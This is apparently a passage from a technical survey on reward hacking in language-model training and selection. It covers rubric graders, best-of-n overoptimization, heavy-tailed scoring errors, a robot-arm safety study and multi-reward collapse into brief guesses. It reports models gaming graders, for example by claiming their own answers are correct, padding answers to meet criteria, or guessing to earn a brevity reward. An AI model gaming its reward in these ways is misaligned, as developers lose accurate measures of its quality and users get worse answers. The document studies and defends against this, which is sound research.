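Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that a grader newly credited a model with satisfying. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of these credits that three stronger models all rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

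Models can also learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that trained answers claimed to be correct, and that the grader could reward them for it. When such answers were marked again with instructions not to give credit for claims alone, their scores fell. The paper also removed credit when the passage the grader quoted as evidence was missing or was only a heading. After 600 training steps, all eight answers to a question got full marks in 41.2% of cases, so the rubric could no longer distinguish between them.

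Accurate marking doesn't solve the whole problem, because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three-model panel compare the medical model's answers from before and after training with the stronger grader. When given the rubric, the panel preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the earlier answers on 78.4%. On 7-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

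The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% went to criteria that penalized errors or unwanted material. Nobody can list every way an answer can be misleading or bloated, whereas the things a good answer should mention are easy to list. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of penalizing criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, conciseness was close to an omitted attribute, and training reduced it in exchange for more coverage.

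The judges without a rubric were language models too, so their preference isn't proof. But a bias toward long answers can't explain it, because they preferred the shorter ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medical consultations over three training runs. One judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in about two of every three pairs, and a judge from another model family preferred it in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training grader also preferred the untrained model, but by a smaller margin, so developers who test a model with such a judge will tend to underestimate the damage.

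### Changing the grader

The simplest remedy is to use a better grader. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The better grader also reduced the loss of overall quality, as judged without a rubric, from 2.3 points to about 1 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science.

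Cost is the main obstacle, since a grader has to mark every answer at every step. Yang and colleagues' stronger grader cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they could afford it only for occasional checks. Developers can still use such checks to decide when to stop training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside grader. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should be close if the model has learned the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, this measure of closeness peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

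### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues kept the cheap grader but changed the rubric at every step. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria. It drops the same criteria for every answer to a question so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns no points when that criterion is dropped.

Dropout adds noise to the answers' scores but, on average, leaves their relative merits unchanged. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 5 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of five criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 2.5 points, but the first loses its whole lead half the time and the second only once in 32. Training therefore reinforces broad improvements more steadily than narrow ones. Yang and colleagues offer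 this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation. One drawback is that an answer that leads by meeting the one essential criterion is reinforced as unsteadily as one that leads by exploiting a single criterion with a trick.

Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average mark late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak marks were about the same with and without dropout, so the method mainly slows the decline. In science the mark still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

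Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and this version did better in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

An existing method, POW3R, does roughly the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ most. It did worse than no remedy, at 27.0% in medicine. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model is often learning to game those criteria.

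### Tracking each dimension separately

In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) examined which parts of the total score rose during training. They sorted the criteria for general chat questions into five dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total kept rising while communication style stagnated. Within that dimension, conciseness scores fell steadily as the model padded its answers with redundant material to satisfy other criteria. This decline did not show in the total because those other criteria carried far more weight.

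Their remedy is to score each dimension separately, rescale the scores so that every dimension varies equally within the group, and average them with equal weights. The table shows average test scores late in training for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
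| Ordinary rubric mark | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Half the criteria dropped | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Dimensions marked separately | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

Even training with the ordinary rubric improved the model on all four tests, including GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. So rubric training can teach real ability even when it also teaches bad habits. Separating the dimensions helped least in medicine, where the weights were already the most balanced.

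However, the rescaling overrides the designers' priorities among the dimensions. In a group of two answers, if one is much more accurate and the other is slightly shorter, the two leads would cancel out exactly. The commuter example has the same problem, which comes from normalizing by the candidates present.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) automates the monitoring and uses a learned preference model with three dimensions instead of a written rubric. If the differences between answers become concentrated in one dimension, the system reduces that dimension's weight and limits how far the model being trained can move from its starting point. The trained model won 56.5% of comparisons on a chat benchmark after correction for length, compared with 41.9% for a model trained on a single score. The two models were also trained with different kinds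 of reward model, so it is unclear how much the monitoring contributed.

None of these methods can supply a criterion that the rubric leaves out. Xia and colleagues also tried adding the score from a general model of human preferences. Adding only the part of that score that the rubric couldn't explain worked better than adding the whole score. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

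### Training a model on its own marks

A developer could have the model grade its own answers instead of paying for a separate grader. If the model favored its own writing by a uniform amount, the answers' relative scores would not change, because the model wrote every answer in the group.

As with an agent's forecasts of success, grading errors that vary between answers are more dangerous than errors that affect all answers equally. If the same model writes and grades the answers, and it incorrectly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, it will tend to make that claim and mark it correct. A correct answer could lose marks, and training would then strengthen the error. A separate grader may share this error, but it is less likely to share all of the first model's errors.

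The grader may also change as the model trains, since they are the same network. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a model and its grader adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

There is little direct evidence on models that grade their own answers against a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work noting that gains on self-graded rubrics may not carry over to stronger graders. The closest well-documented case is training a model on its own certainty, which ended in collapse. A rubric at least ties the grades to criteria from outside the model, unless the model also writes the rubric.

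## Picking the best of many answers with a learned scorer

A developer can also use a scorer without training the model on its scores. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a question, the scorer rates each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The scorer is usually a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings from pairs of answers in which people have chosen the one they prefer.

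An answer can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer made an error. Picking the highest-scoring answer out of a hundred selects for both, even though the model could have written any of them anyway.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose two answers both have a true value of 0, and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The expected average is 0 and the expected gap is about 1.13, so the winner's expected score is about 0.56, although its true value is 0.

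The highest of n scores is below v only if all n scores are below v. If the scores are independent, the chance of this is F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the chance that a single score is below v. For 100 scores from a standard normal distribution, this chance is one half at v = 2.46.

| Equally good answers | Winner's expected overestimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
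| 100 | 2.51 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that it doesn't require the options to be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the truly best option. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and its true value is no higher than B's, so estimate minus true value is at least as large for W as for B. If B's estimate is right on average, W's is either right or too high on average.

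The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If three options have true values one standard error apart, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average, compared with 0.85 for equal options. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after a reader noticed an error in their simulation.

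### Noise in a weighted sum

When the score is a weighted sum and the errors on the criteria are independent, the variance of the total's error is

Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error on criterion i. Suppose a scorer gives accuracy a weight of 5, clarity 2 and politeness 1, and its error on each is 1 point. The variance is 25 + 4 + 1 = 30, and the standard deviation is about 5.5. Among 100 equally good answers, the winner's total is then too high by an average of 2.51 × 5.5, or 13.7 points, and 11.5 of those points come from accuracy.

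Halving the error on accuracy reduces the overestimate to 8.4 points, while eliminating the error on politeness reduces it only to 13.5. A designer with a limited budget for better measurement should therefore start with the criterion whose weight multiplied by its error is largest.

The errors may not be independent. For example, a confident tone might raise an answer's scores for both accuracy and clarity. If the errors on all three criteria always rose and fell together, the total's standard deviation would be 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, and the overestimate would be 20 points. But an error that is the same for every answer doesn't add to the curse.

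### Shrinking the estimates

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. But if the errors are larger for some answers than for others, the answer with the highest score may not be the best choice.

The usual correction is to pull each score toward the average for answers of that kind, and to pull noisier scores further. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and a score v has error variance σ², the best estimate is

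m + (v − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose proofs of a theorem have an average true value of 5, with a standard deviation of 2. A long proof scores 8 with a standard error of 3, and a short one scores 7 with a standard error of 1. Shrinking each score toward the average gives estimates of 5.9 for the long proof and 6.6 for the short one, so the short proof is the better choice.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that choosing by the shrunken estimates removes the expected disappointment and, on average, leads to choices at least as good as those based on the raw scores. Both results require the right m and τ. If a designer assumes that true values vary more than they do, the estimates shrink too little and stay too high. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from. In practice, a designer has to estimate them from past cases.

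Shrinking a criterion's scores in a weighted sum amounts to reducing its weight. If half the variance in the accuracy scores is error, accuracy's weight falls from 5 to 2.5, and if a fifth of the variance in the clarity scores is error, clarity's falls from 2 to 1.6. These reductions reflect error in the scores, and the designer may still value accuracy as much as before.

A developer who only wants to know how good the winner is can score it again with an independent scorer. The second score had no part in the selection, so the selection didn't inflate it.

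### How the true score rises and then falls

With independent normal errors, the winner's true value keeps rising as n grows, though more slowly than its score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI found that with real reward models, the winner's true value eventually falls. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" scorer labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller proxy scorers with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold scorer.

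One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the answers that best-of-n selection chose with a 12-million-parameter proxy:

| Answers sampled | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

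The gold scorer rated the pothole above the sponge, so it is only a proxy for human judgment too.

Results for single questions jump around like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. To describe them, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the answers from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier each has become. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score's gain was

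- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much early optimization helps, and β how quickly further optimization spoils the gain. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) for selection and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, so there is no universal best n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, selection gives these results:

| n | d | Gain in true score |
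|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking the best of ten answers provides most of the possible gain. Gao and colleagues used data up to n = 1,000 to choose the formula for selection, which then correctly predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimization. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data helped, but going over the same data four times did not. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the answers from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced the gain from optimization but hardly changed the distance at which the true score peaked.

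Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than picking the best of many answers did for a similar gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since independent normal noise can't cause such a fall. Heavy optimization finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and the proxy's scores for such answers are unreliable.

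### What later work added

Some newer methods train a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without an explicit scorer, and correcting for answer length didn't eliminate it.

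Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Beyond some point, more optimization can't help unless the scorer has more data, and the gain grows very slowly with extra data. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

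They tested the data part of the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true score, compared with 57% for M itself. But plain log M explained 99.0%, so that proxy's results barely distinguish the two. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M.

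The rule suggests letting n grow with the amount of training data, M. The proof doesn't establish whether n should grow as fast as M or only as fast as its square root. It also gives only an upper bound on the gain, so a developer can't use it to work out how much worse the results would be if n were too large.

### When rare, huge errors dominate

The shape of the error distribution matters as well as the size of the errors. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, values quickly become rarer as they get more extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that a value exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so a few values can be enormous.

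Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyzed a proxy score equal to true value plus error. If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty can make the expected true value arbitrarily high, and part of every increase in the proxy is an increase in true value.

If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average proxy score by any amount with almost no KL penalty and almost no gain in true value. Suppose an answer's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that produces such scores once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1.5 with a KL divergence of only 0.013. Producing scores above a million once in a million answers gives the same gain with a divergence of 0.00003.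 If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 1.1.

Such a model gives its usual answers 99.9% of the time, so its true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, where "catastrophic" means only that the optimization achieved nothing. They prove that the penalty wouldn't rule out such a model, but not that training would find one.

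In a weighted sum, one heavy-tailed criterion can decide the winner even if its weight is small. With the distribution above, dividing the weight by ten makes extreme contributions a thousand times rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Facebook's uncapped post scores appear to follow such a distribution. Capping the score prevents the problem, but sometimes extreme values are accurate. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

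Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score far too highly. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03. It would also require a KL divergence of 13.35, the same as picking the best of about 1.7 million answers. This is good evidence against enormous errors in those models that can be exploited at a low KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

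If tails are light, something else must explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value, so that whatever fools the scorer also makes the answer worse. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can stop selection from helping. Suppose the scorer is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the mean. Nearly all the highest scores then go to ordinary answers, and the average true value levels off however high the bar. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, the overall mean, but it works out at 1 standard deviation.)

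### A weighted sum that steers a robot

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection with a weighted sum. A model controlling a simulated robot arm proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. The scorer predicted the result of each sequence, gave it a safety score and a task score, and chose the one with the highest total, weighting the two scores equally. The researchers made the scorer's predictions wrong by either misplacing objects by about 10 centimeters or making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly.

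| 60 tasks | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed scorer | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect scorer | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selection still helped on average, but the scorer's errors removed about four fifths of the safety improvement. In some groups of tasks, more candidates made results worse. With an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks near human hands fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such groups because they showed the effect, and this one had only 50 episodes at each setting.

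Considering only movements that the scorer predicted to be safe didn't solve the problem. When the researchers applied this gate to saved decisions, the chosen movement broke a safety rule in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. A larger pool contains more unsafe movements that the scorer wrongly predicts to be safe, and the gate doesn't exclude them because it relies on the same predictions.

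### Using several scorers

Averaging scorers that make different mistakes cancels some of the error. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) shows how correlation between the scorers' errors limits the benefit. Suppose each scorer's evidence for the right answer to a yes-or-no question has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Scorers | Correct if errors are independent | Correct if errors correlate at 0.5 |
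|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92% |

Five copies of a scorer trained on the same data may help less than two scorers of different kinds. When the scorers aren't equally good, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, where μ is each scorer's average evidence for the right answer and Σ is the covariance matrix of their errors. Milli and colleagues' formula for weighting reactions in a feed has the same form. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work by Jacob Eisenstein and others. According to its subtitle, ensembles of scorers "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

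A designer can also penalize disagreement among scorers. If three scorers give one answer 9, 8 and 4, and another 7, 6.5 and 6, the first has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves 4.4 and 6, so the second answer is chosen.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces rewards during training when value estimates in an ensemble disagree or when simulated human raters do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used simple grid worlds and simulated control tasks, not language models. The method relies on large errors coming with disagreement. If every scorer overrates long answers, the scorers will agree about a bad long answer and the penalty will be small.

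### Choosing how hard to select

If a developer can get true scores for a modest sample of answers, the simplest remedy is to find the number of candidates, n, at which the true score peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for this called HedgeTune. It uses answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the point at which selecting more strongly by proxy score would stop raising the true score.

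The method relies on a theorem that the expected true score has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose an answer is good if the proxy ranks it between the 50th and 90th percentiles or above the 99.9th, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n selection then picks a good answer 61% of the time at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 63% at n = 1,000. The theorem does hold if the true score changes direction only once as the proxy score rises. A developer who can't be sure of this should check the whole range of n.

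HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n selection, which picks answers at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If λ is 1, answers scoring 3, 2 and 1 have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. As λ grows, the method gets closer to always picking the top-scoring answer. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a proxy that was accurate except for the top 5% of answers, where they reversed its relation to the true score. When selecting from about 50 or more answers, the best λ gave a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n did. They designed the flaw and knew the true scores, so a developer with a small sample and an unknown flaw might gain less.

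Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection on the robot with 75 candidates. Safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly. With misplaced objects, safe completion rose by only 1.3 points. These figures come from the best of several settings for each kind of error. With 600 episodes per setting, even the larger gains are about one and a half standard errors.

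They also refitted the weights on safety and task progress, using Wang and colleagues' method for combining scorers. On the hardest tasks near human hands, when the arm responded too strongly, soft selection completed 43 of 50 episodes safely with the new weights, compared with 34 with the old ones. Across all 57 tasks held back for testing, the improvement under the same error was only 1.6 points. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights made both safety and completion worse.

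Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that ordinary selection can get worse once n is too large. They propose a method that avoids this by limiting how strongly the choice can favor rare answers, using the same χ² measure as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary selection rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy rose and leveled off.

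No method can fully make up for a bad scorer, though. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, there are cases where its true score is at least ¼√(C × ε²) below a good policy's. ε² is the scorer's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers, and C is larger when good answers are rarer. If good answers make up 1% of the model's output, C is 100, and a typical scoring error of 0.1 can leave the method's true score at least 0.25 below the good policy's.

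### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction of candidates, such as the best 1%. This limits the damage from a rare, terrible answer that gets a very high score. Suppose the model writes such an answer once in 10,000 attempts. Taking the highest score among 10,000 answers would select a terrible one 63% of the time. Picking at random from the top 1% would select one only 1% of the time, because no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the original model. However, the proxy score is also lower on average. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 averages 3.9.

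The protection depends on the original model, since a harmful answer that it gives 1% of the time could fill the whole top 1%. The fraction must not be too small either. Kwa and colleagues' results also cover quantilizers, which pick at random from all answers scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the average true value falls back to the original model's as the threshold rises and the fraction shrinks.

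To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the answers' true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer gives each answer its true value, except for one in a thousand, chosen regardless of quality, which it scores above all the others.

| Sampling from the top | Share of misjudged answers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
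| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The best fraction depends on how often the scorer makes such errors, and a developer can estimate that only by checking high-scoring answers some other way.

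## Training a language model to be both correct and brief

A weighted sum can fail even when every score in it is accurate. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on math problems with two rewards that a program can check exactly. One reward was for a correct result, and the other was for using fewer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). When the researchers added the two rewards together, the models stopped working through the problems and guessed.

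### Comparing answers to the same question

The training method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Gunjal and colleagues also used with rubrics. For each answer in a group written for the same question, it converts the reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces an answer or, if it is negative, discourages it. If two of eight answers are correct and correctness is the only reward, the correct ones each have an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

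Because of the division, only the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter, so rewards of 100 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

### What the sum did

The main measure is pass@4, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts. After training on correctness alone, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.634 and wrote 310 tokens on average. After training on the sum, it had a pass@4 of 0.220 and wrote about nine tokens, which is only enough for an answer.

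One problem was to find the remainder when 46 to the power of 925 is divided by 21. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, worked it out in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4 when trained on correctness alone. The same model answered 1 in eight tokens when trained on the sum.

After training on the sum, the larger model succeeded 20.7% of the time with one attempt and only slightly more often with four, so it must have made nearly the same guess each time.

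The guesses still beat the untrained model, which had a pass@4 of 0.076. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and the untrained model averaged 497, so it probably reached the limit on most problems. On this test, training on the sum mainly kept the model from learning what training on correctness would have taught it. In a programming experiment, training on the sum left the model worse than before. The rewards were for passing all the tests and for running in under 60 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B had a pass@4 of 0.459 before training, 0.593 after training on correctness and 0.350 after training on the sum. The last score was lower because the model had learned to write fast programs that were wrong.

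### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues explain the collapse with a model of two actions, easy and careful. (A third action earns no reward and soon disappears.) The easy action always gives a brief answer, which is correct with probability η. The careful action gives a brief, correct answer with the same probability η. Otherwise it gives a long answer, which is correct with probability ρ.

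Let f(1,0) be the combined reward for an answer that is correct but long, f(0,1) for one that is brief but wrong, and so on. If the rule treats the two rewards alike, f(1,0) equals f(0,1), and the easy action's average lead is

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1,0) − f(0,0)).

Both actions earn the full f(1,1) with probability η, so that term cancels when we compare their expected rewards. In the remaining cases, the easy action always earns one reward, while the careful action earns one with probability ρ and nothing otherwise. The easy action has the higher expected reward only because the careful action sometimes earns nothing.

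With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.9 and a plain sum, the careful action is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time, for a total of 1.01. The easy action is correct 10% of the time and always brief, for a total of 1.10, which gives it a lead of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The lead disappears only if the careful action never fails or if every answer is both brief and correct.

Li and colleagues prove that in this model GRPO ends up choosing the easy action whatever mix it starts from. The proof covers every rule that treats the rewards alike and gives more for one reward than for none. Careful answers can become more common before easy ones replace them, as happened in a calculated run that began with 45% careful answers and 5% easy ones. If the designer's true values are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the careful action is worth 0.83 and the easy one 0.19.

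The study calls this multi-reward hacking, which occurs when the policy that maximizes the combined reward is worse, by the designer's true values, than some policy with a lower combined reward. This can happen even when neither reward is mistaken. Here the program identifies correct answers and counts tokens accurately, and the designer may want both correctness and brevity. The error is in the weighting, because an equally weighted sum makes a brief wrong answer worth as much as a long correct one.

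### Why a smaller weight may only delay the collapse

Lowering the weight on brevity may not fix the problem under GRPO, because dividing by the spread of rewards in the group can cancel the weight. It should work if only average rewards matter, since the careful action then has the higher average whenever brevity's weight divided by correctness's weight is less than ρ.

Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and a group of eight answers contains one long correct answer, three brief wrong ones and four long wrong ones. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.61, the brief wrong ones −0.17 and the long wrong ones −0.52, so training discourages guessing. If the long correct answer had been wrong too, three answers would have a reward of 0.1 and five would have 0, with an average of 0.0375 and a standard deviation of 0.048. Each brief guess would then get an advantage of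 1.29. A brevity weight of 0.5 or 0.001 would give the same advantage, because the weight scales both the reward's distance from the average and the standard deviation that distance is divided by.

Groups with no correct answer are common when the problems are hard. Before training, Qwen3-4B failed all four attempts on 92% of the test problems, and Qwen3-1.7B failed all four on 86%.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the weight on brevity can be, relative to correctness, before GRPO switches to the easy action. Their calculation assumes that no answer can be both brief and correct (η = 0) and that each group has eight answers.

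| Chance that a careful answer is correct (ρ) | Safe ratio, starting mostly careful | Safe ratio, starting mostly easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | anything below 1 | anything below 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | none found, down to 0.001 |

A training set mixes easy and hard problems, so a weight on brevity that is safe for most of them can still encourage the model to guess on the rest.

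The experiments included a second side reward, for giving a negative number as the final answer. It imitates a flaw in a grader, since only about 5% of the problems have negative solutions. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the side reward, pass@4 was as follows:

| Side reward | Model | Correctness alone | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.202 |
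| Brevity | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.213 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.481 | 0.040 |
| Negative answer | Qwen3-4B | 0.634 | 0.616 |

The weights worked in one case out of four, and the same weights that protected the larger model from the negative-answer trick ruined the smaller one. On the smaller model, the researchers also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for negative answers. All of them led to almost 100% negative answers, though the smaller weights took longer to do so. An even smaller weight might have delayed this beyond the 500 training steps.

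A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which restores the effect of the weight. The safe ratio in the two-action model is then ρ. The study tested this variant only with equal weights, where it also collapsed, so it is not known whether a small weight would work without the division.

A penalty for moving away from the original model, a common remedy for reward hacking, didn't help. With a weak penalty Qwen3-4B still collapsed, and with a strong one it learned almost nothing. Another method adjusted the weight on brevity during training, aiming for half the answers to be brief. Once more than half were, the weight fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. Recovery is probably hard because a model that repeats one guess gets the same reward for every answer in the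 group, and GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group.

### Requiring a correct answer first

Li and colleagues' own method, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. If R_P is 1 for a correct answer, R_A is 1 for a brief one, and both are otherwise 0, the reward is

R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ).

Driving scores use this kind of gate for collisions. λ sets how much brevity adds to the reward for a correct answer, and the main experiments used λ = 1. The table compares the gate with three other rules, giving the reward for each kind of answer and then the results for Qwen3-4B.

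| | Equal sum | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief and wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Long and correct | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Brief and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **pass@4 after training** | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.581 |
| **Average tokens** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 175 |
| **Answers both brief and correct** | 20.7% | 20.0% | 20.5% | 33.2% |

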